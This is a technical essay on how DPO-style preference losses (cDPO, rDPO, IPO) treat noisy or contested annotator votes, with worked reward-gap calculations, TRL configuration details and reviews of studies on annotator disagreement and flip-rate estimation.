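| DPO | `sigmoid` (the default) | 0 (the default) | β |
| cDPO | `sigmoid` | ε (documented in older versions) | β |
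| rDPO | `robust` | ε | β |
| IPO | `ipo` | no documented role | τ |

In older versions, the same `label_smoothing` setting controlled both cDPO and rDPO. A value of 0.1 lowered the target for the seven-to-three vote from 0.85 to 0.66 under the default loss but raised it to 1.10 under `robust`. This was easy to miss because Hugging Face described the setting for robust DPO as a way "to apply this conservative loss". Selecting `robust` and leaving `label_smoothing` at its default of 0 gives ordinary DPO.

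Hugging Face now defines the setting for robust DPO as the probability that a label is flipped and gives 0.1 as a typical value. Its current documentation no longer covers cDPO, so anyone who wants to use it will need to check the code of their installed version. The configuration also contains `label_smoothing_factor`, a similarly named setting that belongs to Hugging Face's general-purpose trainer and is separate from the ε in cDPO and rDPO.

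Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* includes sample configurations for reproducing published methods. The robust DPO configuration uses β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, as in the examples above. The IPO configuration doesn't set `beta`, so τ takes the default of 0.1. Its learning rate of 0.01 is 10,000 times the trainer's default and a poor starting point for a language model. Azar and colleagues used that rate for bandit policies with three parameters.

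Response length makes a larger difference to IPO. In the documentation for version 0.9.4, Hugging Face stated that the IPO loss averages log-likelihoods over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a response, whereas DPO sums them. It attributed the averaging to the IPO paper by Azar and colleagues, but the loss and algorithm in that paper use the probability of the whole response, which corresponds to summing the log-likelihoods.

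At τ = 0.1, the seven-to-three vote has a target of 2, but what that target requires depends on whether the loss uses sums or averages. With sums, the log-probabilities of the two whole responses must move apart by 2, which changes the odds by a factor of 7.4. With averages, the mean change per word must be 2 higher in A than in B. Counting each word as one token, training could reach the target by raising the log-probability of each of A's 53 words by 1 and lowering that of each of B's 356 words by 1. The gap between the whole responses would then be 409, compared with 8.5 under DPO and 11 under rDPO. If A's words were already too probable to rise that much, B's would have to fall further.

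At the same setting, averaging turns IPO from the most restrained of the four losses on this pair into the least restrained. Again assuming equal changes per word, the developer would have to raise τ from 0.1 to about 20 to bring the gap between the whole responses back to 2. That multiplies τ by the average length of the two responses. Longer responses would need a larger τ, so no single value reproduces the summed loss across a dataset.

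The current TRL documentation no longer mentions averaging for IPO and lists a length-normalised version of the DPO loss as a separate option, `sigmoid_norm`. IPO results from TRL are comparable with the gaps calculated here only if the TRL version used sums the log-probabilities.

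## Training with one label per pair

When a dataset has one label per pair, annotators appear unanimous on every pair. But the network uses the same parameters for all pairs, so a pair's reward gap also depends on the labels of other pairs. The gap can reflect the population's preferences if that dependence is strong, but if it is weak, the gap reflects the choice of the one annotator who labeled the pair.

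### Memorising and pooling

Suppose a dataset contains 100 prompts like the necklace question, each with a short response (A) and a long one (B). For every prompt, seven in ten people in the population prefer the short response, and one annotator labels each pair. On average, 70 labels favor the short response and 30 favor the long one.

A network that memorises has a separate parameter for each pair, so each gap follows its own label. A network that pools uses only which response is shorter, so it gives all 100 pairs the same gap m. Under DPO, the derivative of the total loss with respect to m is 100·σ(m) − 70, which is zero when σ(m) = 0.7, so the model learns the vote share even though each pair has only one vote.

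With ε = 0.1 and τ = β, the two extremes give these gaps:

| Loss | Pooled gap, all 100 pairs | Memorised gap, 70 pairs with an A label | Memorised gap, 30 pairs with a B label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.85 | +∞ | −∞ |
| cDPO | 0.66 | 2.20 | −2.20 |
| rDPO | 1.10 | no limit | no limit (negative) |
| IPO | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

Under pooling, the caps in cDPO and IPO hardly matter, because a larger β in DPO would have much the same effect. Under memorisation, only the caps keep the gaps finite, but they don't correct the direction of the gaps, so the model still learns to favour the long response on the 30 pairs with a B label.

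IPO's memorised gaps average 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.20. This equals its pooled gap because IPO's target is linear in the vote share, so memorisation spreads out the gaps without changing their average. cDPO's memorised gaps average 0.88, higher than its pooled gap of 0.66.

Pooling can also give pairs the wrong gap. If half the pairs in a group split nine to one and half split evenly, the group's vote share is still 0.7 and DPO still gives every pair a gap of 0.85. The gaps that match the population's preferences are 2.20 for the nine-to-one pairs and zero for the evenly split pairs, so the model is overconfident about the evenly split pairs even though it hasn't memorised anything. Pooling works well only if the network groups pairs by the features that annotators' preferences depend on.

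### Why rDPO's correction needs pooling

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends rDPO for a dataset with 15% label noise, on the grounds that it "provably recovers the clean DPO objective in expectation". This expectation averages over all the ways the labels could have flipped, but a pair with one label gives only one outcome, flipped or not. Training therefore approximates the expectation only when many pairs share the same gap.

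If a tenth of the labels in the group of 100 flip, about 66 will favour A. rDPO still recovers the correct gap of 0.85 if the network pools the labels. If the network memorises them instead, rDPO increases the gap for 66 pairs and decreases it for the other 34, faster than DPO would.

The group also has to be large enough. At a true vote share of 0.7 and ε = 0.1, about 10% of groups of ten have no finite rDPO optimum by chance, the same as for panels of ten annotators. Fewer than one in a million groups of 100 have this problem. Groups must be larger when the preference is clearer. At a true share of 0.95, about 16% of groups of 100 still have no finite optimum.

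The same guide recommends IPO when the noise rate is unknown, because "mislabeled pairs have bounded influence". This is only partly right. A mislabeled pair that the model memorises ends up at a gap of −0.5, but its gradient during training has no bound.

### How training moves from one to the other

Real networks fall between the extremes, and their position changes during training. In a simple model, each pair's gap is the sum of a part shared by all 100 pairs and a part of its own, both starting at zero. Under DPO, every label initially pushes with strength 0.5. Seventy labels push the shared part up and 30 push it down, for a net push of 20, while only the pair's own label pushes its own part, with strength 0.5. The shared part therefore moves 40 times as fast and settles near 0.85 while the pairs' own parts are still small.

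Once the shared part settles, the pushes on it cancel, but those on the individual parts don't. Each B label still pushes its own pair's gap down with strength 0.7, and the gaps on those 30 pairs eventually turn negative. Under plain gradient descent, this takes roughly ten times as long as the shared part takes to settle. A developer who stops in between gets the pooled gaps rather than the memorised ones that further training produces. With only ten similar pairs, the shared part starts just four times as fast as the individual parts, so the network memorises the labels on unusual prompts sooner.

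*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) offers some indirect evidence for this picture. It measures how fragile each pair's reward gap is under a small change to the model, and finds that deliberately flipped labels are more common among the fragile pairs. This would be expected if flipped labels had little support from similar pairs, although other explanations are possible.

### What five votes can and cannot fix

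Collecting a few votes per pair reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If a population splits 70–30, five independent annotators all choose A with probability 0.7⁵, or 16.8%, and all choose B with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.2%. About 17% of such pairs therefore look unanimous. If the network memorises each pair's votes, the possible panels give these gaps at ε = 0.1:

| Votes for A | Probability | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | IPO |
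|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.8% | +∞ | 2.20 | none | 0.5 |
| 4 | 36.0% | 1.39 | 1.05 | 1.95 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 30.9% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 13.2% | −0.41 | −0.32 | −0.51 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 2.8% | −1.39 | −1.05 | −1.95 | −0.3 |
| 0 | 0.2% | −∞ | −2.20 | none | −0.5 |

DPO's target exceeds the 0.85 implied by the population's preferences in 53% of cases, and the majority of the panel prefers the wrong response in 16%. The panel is still a large improvement on a single label, which always gives an infinite target and favors the wrong response 30% of the time. Keeping falsely unanimous pairs below 1% would take 13 votes per pair.

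A developer can't identify the false cases from the votes. Suppose annotators would split 70–30 on half of a dataset's pairs and 99–1 on the other half. About 15% of the pairs with five matching votes would then be 70–30 pairs.

### Degenerate optima on finite data

Fisch and colleagues, who proved that DPO's optimal gaps are infinite in the memorising case, also showed that a policy is optimal if it gives every recorded loser zero probability and every recorded winner any probability above zero. Such a policy can give almost all its probability to responses that nobody compared. If the only annotator of a contested pair chose the response that most annotators would reject, the response that most would prefer is recorded as the loser and gets zero probability.

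They also analyse a toy language model in which a response's probability depends only on how often it uses each token. Training on one pair of equally long responses steadily lowers an upper bound on the winner's probability. Probability shifts to strings that repeat the token whose count in the winner most exceeds its count in the loser. The winner's probability falls faster when the two responses are similar. Stopping early enough to preserve the winner's probability in similar pairs therefore leaves the model underfitted on pairs whose responses differ more.

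The proof of infinite gaps doesn't apply to IPO, whose target is finite, but Fisch and colleagues object to IPO for a different reason. If the data contains "A beat B" and "B beat C", IPO's optimal log-ratio gap between A and C is 1/τ. Adding the label "A beat C" reduces the gap to 2/(3τ), although the new label should strengthen the case for A. This is partly defensible because IPO's derivation assumes that annotators compare all the responses. By IPO's own objective, the smaller gap is correct and the incomplete dataset makes the gap too large. But preference datasets are nearly always incomplete, so the objection still matters in practice.

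Their main experiment used a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries. They trained an "oracle" reward model on the human preferences and used it to relabel every pair. They then built training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying the share in which the longer summary was preferred from 20% to 80%. They tuned β from 0.01 to 100 and τ from 0.01 to 25. When the longer summary was preferred in half the pairs or fewer, every method that distilled an explicit reward model scored higher under the oracle than both DPO and IPO. The best β and τ also varied with the length bias, so values that work on one dataset may not work on another.

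IPO's cap didn't prevent the damage here, and there is little reason to expect that it would, because the pairs agreed about length and pooling them trained the model on that bias. A second test used the Anthropic helpfulness data without an added bias, which is closer to the usual situation. Against the starting model, DPO won 64.2% of comparisons and the best distillation method won 65.8%, according to a language-model judge. Replacing DPO's infinite targets with finite ones made little difference to quality in that test.

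### Mislabelled pairs and uncertain pairs

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) compares two kinds of noise. In a mislabelled dataset, each label flips with the same probability ε. In an uncertain dataset, a label is correct with probability σ(Δ/ω), where Δ is the true difference in reward between the two responses and ω is the level of uncertainty. Errors in an uncertain dataset therefore occur mostly on pairs with similar true rewards.

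The theory uses a simplified model in which prompts form two clusters on a high-dimensional sphere. Each prompt has two possible one-token responses, and the correct one depends on the prompt's cluster. Gradient descent trains only the last layer and stops early, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. The loss can be DPO, IPO or SLiC, which uses a hinge loss.

In this regime, the model's decision boundary stays close to its initial direction, which depends on the average position of the prompts with each label. This dependence on averages is called pooling. Randomly flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies the difference between the two averages by about 1 − 2ε, but barely changes its direction if there are enough labels.

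Im and Li prove that, with well-separated clusters, the model ranks nearly all new pairs correctly if ε is below one half by a margin that shrinks as the dataset grows. For uncertain labels, they convert ω into an equivalent flip rate and obtain the same error bound, with a correction that is negligible for large models. The required number of labels grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same factor as in Chowdhury and colleagues' bound for rDPO. As ε approaches one half, the error rate rises roughly linearly to 50%.

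The result is more useful as a qualitative guide than as a guarantee. Its conditions require the clusters' mean directions to be at least about 157° apart. The required dataset size grows with this angle, so the minimum is about 26 billion labels.

The theorem also considers only whether the gap has the right sign. Gaps of 0.2 and 20 count as equally correct, so the theorem doesn't measure overconfidence. Because it assumes one true reward function, it covers errors and close calls but not differences in taste.

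Their experiments are better evidence for the general pattern. They fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, for two epochs (passes through the data) with flip rates from 0 to 0.5. Accuracy stayed high up to larger flip rates on a behaviour whose positive and negative examples were well separated inside the model than on one whose examples were less separated. This held for DPO, IPO and SLiC.

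Im and Li leave noise-robust losses to future work, but their theorem requires only that a loss have a negative slope at a gap of zero and bounded curvature. cDPO and rDPO meet both conditions, so the guarantee appears to extend to them. Near the start of training, all these losses push the model in the same direction.

### Measurements of over-optimization

Over-optimization usually means a decline in quality caused by too much training against an imperfect measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied it in RLHF by using a "gold" reward model in place of human judgment and optimizing against a second reward model trained on its labels. Overconfident optimization is a different problem, in which the model learns a larger reward gap between two responses than the vote share supports, and a model can do this on contested pairs and still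 write good responses.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues looked for the same decline in DPO, IPO and SLiC in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. As the models moved further from the reference policy, their win rates rose and then fell. With weak penalties (low β), the best results came after only a quarter of an epoch.

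IPO was less prone to this than DPO. At the same β, it stayed closer to the reference policy, and the largest model showed little or no decline. Part of this difference comes from the scale of β, since IPO's targets are smaller than DPO's at the same β. Rafailov and colleagues used a version of IPO with a target reward gap of 1 instead of ½. Comparing their win rates at equal distance from the reference policy is fairer because it avoids the problem of scale.

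The timing is harder to reconcile with memorisation. After a quarter of an epoch, training has used each pair at most once, so repeated fitting of the same contested labels can't have caused the decline. Features shared across pairs, such as length, are a more likely cause. Rafailov and colleagues found that length explained more of the learned reward in smaller models and in models trained with a stronger penalty (a larger β). A large β may therefore encourage a network to treat the preference for 53 words over 356 in the necklace pair as a general rule about length.

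They also show that DPO doesn't determine a unique policy even when the data record a disagreement. If one annotator prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, DPO's optimum requires only that training change the probabilities of A and B by the same factor. Suppose the reference model gives A and B equal probability and a third response, C, is possible. A policy that splits its output evenly between A and B is then optimal, and so is one that almost always produces C. In a small simulation with one preference pair, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved probability to sequences outside the data, so IPO's cap doesn't prevent this.

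More recent work still reports over-optimization in DPO, but measures it indirectly. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, on the same data with supervised fine-tuning and with DPO at β = 0.05. DPO damaged the model's calibration, making its confidence in its answers less accurate. The tasks had known correct answers, and the rejected responses were wrong labels or empty strings, so no pair was contested. Because the result concerns confidence in answers, testing for overconfident optimization would still require comparing a model's reward gaps with the vote shares of a large panel.

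### Early stopping or a larger β?

Early stopping and a larger β are the usual remedies that need no new loss. Their effect on a memorised label can be calculated. Under plain gradient descent on the pair's own log-ratio gap h, the reward gap m = βh grows at a rate of β² times the label's push. For DPO this gives

m + e^m = 1 + β²t,

where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. The next table gives h for one memorised label, with ε = 0.1 and the IPO loss written as (m − ½)².

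| Training time t | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 0.1 | cDPO, β = 0.1 | rDPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 22 | 16 | 30 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 46 | 22 | 145 | 5.0 |

At t = 100, the four losses with a penalty of 0.1 have similar gaps, so the choice among them matters little to a developer who stops there. At t = 10,000, rDPO's gap is 29 times IPO's. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 makes DPO learn the label faster at first and slows the growth of h later. It never stops that growth, as Fisch and colleagues proved. Developers mostly use optimisers such as AdamW, which rescale gradients, so the timing will differ from the table.

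For pooled pairs, the optimum is already finite, so a larger β brings the policy predictably closer to the reference, while early stopping may end training before the shared gap has converged. However, a large β restrains the policy on clear preferences as well as contested ones.

Early stopping also needs a signal for when to stop. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) argue in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that validation loss is unreliable because it is only a loose proxy for response quality. Rafailov and colleagues likewise found little relation between training loss and win rates.

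Validation loss, however, is well suited to detecting overconfidence, even with one label per pair. On a pair that splits seven to three, the expected DPO loss on a fresh label is 0.61 at a gap of 0.85, 0.95 at a gap of 3 and 2.15 at a gap of −3. The average loss over many held-out pairs rises when the model becomes overconfident. The best stopping point for calibrated gaps may therefore differ from the one for the best responses.

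Barla and colleagues propose to avoid the choice by training several DPO-style models on separate parts of the data. After an adjustment for each prompt, their method gives each response the lowest probability that any model assigns it, then rescales the probabilities. A label that only one model has memorised can't raise a response's probability much, but it can still lower it, so one minority label may suppress the majority's choice. The method improved on DPO in tests with models of 7 to 34 billion parameters.

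Another option is to vary β by pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) cites a finding by Wu and colleagues that the best β is high for pairs with a large reward difference and low for pairs with a small one. Using a low β on close pairs may help the model learn subtle differences in quality when the labels are reliable. But a small reward difference often means that the population is split, which is when a single label is most likely to record the minority's choice. A low β would therefore let the policy move furthest on the pairs whose labels are least reliable.

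## Whether a split vote shows error, a close call or different tastes

The right reward gap for a seven-to-three vote depends on why three annotators dissented. A gap of 0.85 is too small if some of them made mistakes, but any larger gap is overconfident if they wanted a longer answer. A developer who uses cDPO or rDPO has to decide this in advance by choosing ε, usually with little evidence about the annotators.

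### What annotators disagree about

The best human evidence comes from *Diverging Preferences*, the study by Zhang and colleagues that supplied the necklace pair. They obtained the individual votes behind MultiPref, which has four votes per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five on each of about 12,000 pairs, including those that NVIDIA's filter had removed. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about the winner and at least one had more than a slight preference. By that definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Annotators had strong preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

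The researchers then read samples of diverging pairs and assigned causes. A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
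| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is capable of | 4% | 4% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator error, but their table supports a weaker claim. Its last row covers mistakes in the responses, such as hallucinations. A disagreement there reflects annotator error if someone missed the hallucination, but not if they noticed it and thought it minor. The taxonomy has no category for wrong clicks or lapses of attention, so the researchers could not have used it to detect them. They also inferred the causes of disagreement from the text without asking the annotators. Because nearly any two responses differ in length, verbosity is an easy explanation to find. The researchers also left out pairs on which everyone's preference was slight, which removed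 many of the most likely close calls.

The study shows that most diverging pairs give annotators a sensible reason to disagree. It doesn't measure how many votes were wrong, and the overall rate of disagreement isn't enough to work that out. If all annotators had the same true preference on every pair but each reversed 12% of their votes at random, about 40% of four-vote panels would split, which is close to the MultiPref figure. A developer with the votes could check whether three-to-one splits are five times as common as even ones, as they would be in this scenario.

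Reward models trained on these votes did not learn which pairs were contested. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small reward difference identifies a strongly contested pair, using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A Bradley–Terry model trained on every vote scored 0.44 on MultiPref and 0.49 on HelpSteer2, no better than one trained on majority labels. A regression model trained on aggregated HelpSteer2 scores did slightly better on average. Its reward differences averaged 1.57 where annotators agreed on a winner, 1.22 on diverging pairs and 0.86 where they agreed on a tie.

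### Do stronger preferences predict agreement?

Ratings of how much better the winner is might help to separate close calls from firm preferences. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested whether the strength of a preference predicts agreement between annotators. They used HelpSteer3, in which annotators score pairs from −3 to 3. They held out one vote at a time, kept the cases in which all the other annotators on the pair chose the same response, and checked whether the held-out annotator chose it too.

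| Average strength of the other votes | Held-out votes | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Agreement was 3.65 percentage points higher in the strongest group than in the weakest (95% interval 3.0 to 4.3). In a larger portion of the data, with 57,566 held-out votes, the difference was 4.2 points. Khorasani and colleagues caution that the result applies only where the other annotators agree, and that it does not show that strength is a calibrated measure of confidence.

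A more serious problem is that NVIDIA's filter, which keeps the three closest scores if they span at most 2 points, seems to guarantee the two perfect results. Judging by the audit's counts, the release seems to contain only those three scores. A dissent rate of 3.65% among 3,236 votes is 118 dissenting votes. If each came from a different pair with three votes, and the remaining 7,047 votes came from unanimous panels of three, there would be 2,467 pairs, exactly the number in the audit.

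Three nonzero scores that span at most 2 points can disagree on direction only as 1 against −1. Any dissent therefore falls in the weakest group, where the other two votes have the minimum strength. Scores such as 2, 2 and −2 would be excluded from the audit, so the two stronger groups would have shown perfect agreement even if strong votes were no more reliable than weak ones. In the unfiltered HelpSteer2 votes, by contrast, 15% of pairs have strong preferences on both sides.

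### Where the figure of 20–40% noise comes from

Papers on robust preference training often begin with the claim that 20% to 40% of preference labels are noisy. For this claim, *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites only *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024). *ROPO* cites that paper and six studies that Gao and colleagues had already collected in a table, so the citations all lead back to one compilation.

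Gao and colleagues define a noisy preference as one that disagrees with the ground truth, such as the judgement of domain experts. Only one row of their table covers human annotators. Its range of 19% to 37% comes from the MT-Bench study by Zheng and colleagues, which measured how often two judges of the same responses agree. The other rows cover AI judges (15% to over 41%) and reward models (21% to 37%). The original studies compared the choices of these judges and models with human preferences.

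These are rates of disagreement, and they are error rates only if the reference label is always right. Even if every disagreement between two annotators were an error, the flip rate would be lower than the disagreement rate. Two people who each err with probability ε disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε), so disagreement of 19% to 37% would mean a flip rate of 11% to 25%. If annotators split seven to three on a pair, a reward model that picks the majority's choice contradicts 30% of the votes, so it can look noisy even when nobody has made a mistake.

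The figure still affects how developers treat their data. *ROPO* recommends discarding the 20% of pairs with the highest loss, and attributes that setting's success to the noise rates Gao and colleagues report.

### Five accounts of the same vote

Suppose a developer has an enormous panel and knows that exactly 70% of recorded votes favour A. At least five accounts fit.

| Account of the vote | Flip rate ε | People who truly prefer A | Reward gap |
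|---|---|---|---|
| No errors, A slightly better by a common standard | 0 | 70% at any moment | 0.85 |
| Some errors | 0.1 | 75% | 1.10 |
| More errors | 0.2 | 83% | 1.61 |
| All dissent is error | 0.3 | 100% | +∞ |
| Two groups with firm, opposite tastes | 0 | 70%, always the same people | +∞ for one group, −∞ for the other |

Under each account, a randomly chosen annotator has a 70% chance of voting for A, and ten annotators have a 26.7% chance of splitting seven to three in favor of A. Even a panel of a million would not distinguish the accounts, because they all predict the same result. If one model is fitted to both groups, a reward gap of 0.85 matches their combined vote but not the preference of anyone in either group.

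Votes can set an upper limit on ε, because a single flip rate cannot exceed the minority's share of the vote on any pair. A 99-to-1 result from a very large panel would rule out any rate above 0.01. Small panels give a looser test. At ε = 0.1, for example, at most 73% of three-vote panels should be unanimous on average. But no pattern of independent votes can raise the lower limit above zero, because the votes could always have come from a population that splits exactly as recorded and makes no errors.

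### Reward gaps and the annotators' noise scale

Close calls and carelessness are also hard to tell apart, because the Bradley–Terry model contains a hidden unit of measurement. Khorasani and colleagues make the unit explicit by adding a noise scale s:

P(A preferred to B) = σ((r(A) − r(B)) / s).

A larger noise scale s makes votes more random. The votes determine only the ratio of the reward difference to s, so doubling both leaves the expected vote share unchanged. A 70% vote share could come from a reward difference of 0.85 and careful annotators (s = 1), or from a difference of 1.69 and annotators who are twice as noisy (s = 2). DPO fixes s at 1 for every prompt and every person.

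If s were the same everywhere, a developer could absorb the choice of unit into β, but this doesn't work when s differs between annotators. Suppose that half the annotators are careful (s = 1) and half are careless (s = 4), and that A is better by 2. The careful ones choose A 88% of the time and the careless ones 62%. The pooled share is 75%, so DPO learns a gap of 1.11. For a second pair with a true difference of 4, the pooled share is 86% and the learned gap is 1.79. The true difference has doubled but the learned gap has grown by only 61%, so no single β can correct both pairs.

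Routing prompts to different annotators has a larger effect. If two pairs of responses have the same true quality difference of 2, but only careful annotators judge the first pair and only careless annotators judge the second, that difference becomes a gap of 2 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second. At β = 0.1, DPO's optimum then multiplies the reference odds by 485 million for the first pair and by 148 for the second.

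Strength ratings could in principle determine the scale. Khorasani and colleagues prove that the scale is identifiable in their model if each rating corresponds to a known margin in reward units and the margins on a prompt are inconsistent with any fixed set of response scores. For example, if A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1 and A beats C by 1, the mismatch reveals the scale, because consistent scores would make the third margin 2. A single comparison per prompt is never enough. Excluding comparisons of a response with itself, none of the 6,765 HelpSteer2 training prompts and only 12 of the 22,756 in HelpSteer3 meet the condition. Even for those 12, the theorem requires the model's exact comparison scores, which votes do not supply.

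### Evidence that could separate the readings

A developer who can collect more than anonymous votes has several options. None settles the matter alone, but the three readings make different predictions.

| Evidence | Error | Close call | Different tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person judges the pair twice | Answers often change | Answers often change | Answers stay the same |
| The same people dissent on similar pairs | No, if errors are random | No | Yes |
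| Pairs with a known answer | Frequent mistakes | Few mistakes | Few mistakes |
| Strength of the votes | Errors may be strong or slight | Mostly slight | Often strong on both sides |

Asking the same annotators the same question again is the most direct test for different tastes. If each annotator is 70% likely to choose A on each occasion, or if everyone prefers A but each vote flips with probability 0.3, 42% will change their answer on average. If seven people firmly want a short answer and three firmly want a long one, nobody will change. If tastes are firm but annotators slip 10% of the time, 18% would change on average, so the reversal rate can be used to estimate the slip rate ε. The test misses persistent mistakes, because an annotator who has misunderstood the instructions may misunderstand them the same way twice.

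A similar test works without repeating any pair, provided the dataset records which annotator cast each vote. At a random flip rate of 0.3, an annotator has about a 0.2% chance of choosing the minority response on five pairs in a row. If about a third of annotators choose the minority response on every pair that contrasts a short answer with a long one, random slips are not a credible explanation. Each annotator must judge many pairs for this test. MultiPref may be suitable, since its 227 annotators cast an average of about 180 votes each.

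Pairs with a known answer, such as a correct and an incorrect sum, measure annotators' attention. If annotators got 5% of these wrong and made errors at the same rate on the necklace pair, 72% of people would truly prefer A and the gap would be 0.96, so errors would explain little of the split. But error rates on easy sums may not apply to long technical answers, where even a careful annotator can miss a flaw.

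### How developers choose ε

Most developers have none of this evidence and tune ε like any other setting. Chowdhury and colleagues use cross-validation, but the held-out labels come from the same process as the training labels, so they contain the same kinds of errors. Hugging Face's configuration for their method sets ε to 0.1.

Accuracy on noisy labels can still rank models. If a tenth of labels are flipped, a model that is right about 80% of true preferences will match 74% of the recorded ones, and a better model will match more. But accuracy cannot estimate the flip rate, because ε changes the size of a pooled gap but not which response scores higher. In practice, accuracy will differ a little between values of ε, because ε also affects how training proceeds. If an ε of 0.1 gives the highest accuracy, it is a useful training setting, but that isn't evidence that a tenth of the annotators'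 votes were wrong.

Held-out loss can't identify the correct ε, the assumed rate of flipped labels, either. The ordinary DPO loss on new labels is lowest when the reward gap matches the recorded votes, errors included, so ε = 0 gets a lower loss than the correct value. Under the exact likelihood of the random-flip model, several values of ε get the same loss. If 70% of the recorded votes prefer one response, every ε from 0 to 0.3 can predict that share perfectly.

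Other studies tune ε on data with added noise or on a benchmark. For its comparisons with rDPO and cDPO, *ROPO* searched for the best ε up to 0.4, separately for each dataset and amount of artificial noise. Cao and colleagues start from an assumed reliability of 0.9, which corresponds to ε = 0.1. They compared four starting values on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model judges responses against a reference model's. The length-adjusted win rate was 35.5% at 0.9 and about 31% at 0.99, 0.75 and 0.55. Without the adjustment, 0.75 was marginally better than 0.9.

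A benchmark scored by a language-model judge does little to reveal that a model has suppressed a minority preference. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, such a judge picked a winner on 73.8% of MultiPref pairs where annotators' preferences diverged and 73.1% of pairs where they agreed.

### Estimating flips pair by pair

Several methods replace the single flip rate ε with an estimate for each pair or each label. For contested pairs, it matters what evidence these methods use to infer a flip, and whether annotators who consistently share a minority taste would produce the same evidence.

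FA-DPO, the method of Xu and colleagues, uses an auxiliary model to predict how likely a label is to be flipped for a given kind of pair. The model uses the lengths of the responses, their probabilities under the policy, and their rewards, but not annotator identities. These features stay the same when the two responses are swapped, so the model predicts the same flip rate for the necklace pair whether the annotator chose the 53-word answer or the 356-word one.

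Using response length to predict flipped labels is risky, since verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in the human data. If votes split seven to three for the shorter answer whenever lengths differ greatly, FA-DPO can fit them equally well either with a flip rate of zero and a reward gap of 0.85 or with a flip rate of 0.3 and certainty that the shorter answer is better. Xu and colleagues prove that their estimate of the flip model converges to the true one, but only if the policy already predicts people's true preferences.

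The experiments with added noise do not test whether FA-DPO treats close calls or different tastes as errors. The researchers generated flips with a logistic model of the same features that FA-DPO uses, and its estimates correlated closely with the true flip probabilities (r = 0.935). This is good evidence that the method can recover flips that follow its assumptions. However, none of the simulated annotators had different tastes, and the researchers discarded many close calls from UltraFeedback, one of their two datasets, before adding flips. They removed pairs whose scores differed by 0.5 or less, which left 42,400 of 61,100 training pairs.

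RE-PO looks at who cast the vote. Cao and colleagues assume that each pair has one noise-free preference, and that annotator k reports it with probability η_k, the annotator's reliability. If the model gives the recorded winner a probability p, the probability that the label is correct is

w = pη_k / [pη_k + (1 − p)(1 − η_k)].

Training alternates between two steps. The first computes w for every label. The second trains the policy using w as a soft label and sets each annotator's reliability to the average w of that person's labels.

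A small calculation shows what happens to a consistent minority. Take many prompts like the necklace question, with 70% of annotators always choosing the short answer and 30% always choosing the long one. Nobody makes a mistake. The policy pools the prompts and starts from DPO's prediction of 0.7, and everyone starts with a reliability of 0.9. If the policy fits the soft labels fully in each round, the estimates change as follows:

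| Round | Reliability, short-answer group | Reliability, long-answer group | Predicted preference for short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.99 |

By the fourth round, RE-PO counts a vote for the long answer almost entirely as a vote for the short one. The minority's consistency makes this worse, because people who faithfully reported their preference every time get a reliability score near zero, while an annotator who clicked at random would get about one half. The effect would be weaker in a mixed dataset, where the same people side with the majority on other kinds of prompt and so earn a higher average.

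Without annotator identities, RE-PO uses one reliability for the whole dataset, as Cao and colleagues did in their main experiments. In the same example, a starting reliability of 0.9 gives a final reliability of 0.91 and a predicted preference of 74%, while starting at 0.75 gives 0.83 and 80%. Both results reproduce the recorded share of 70%, so the estimates depend on the starting reliability.

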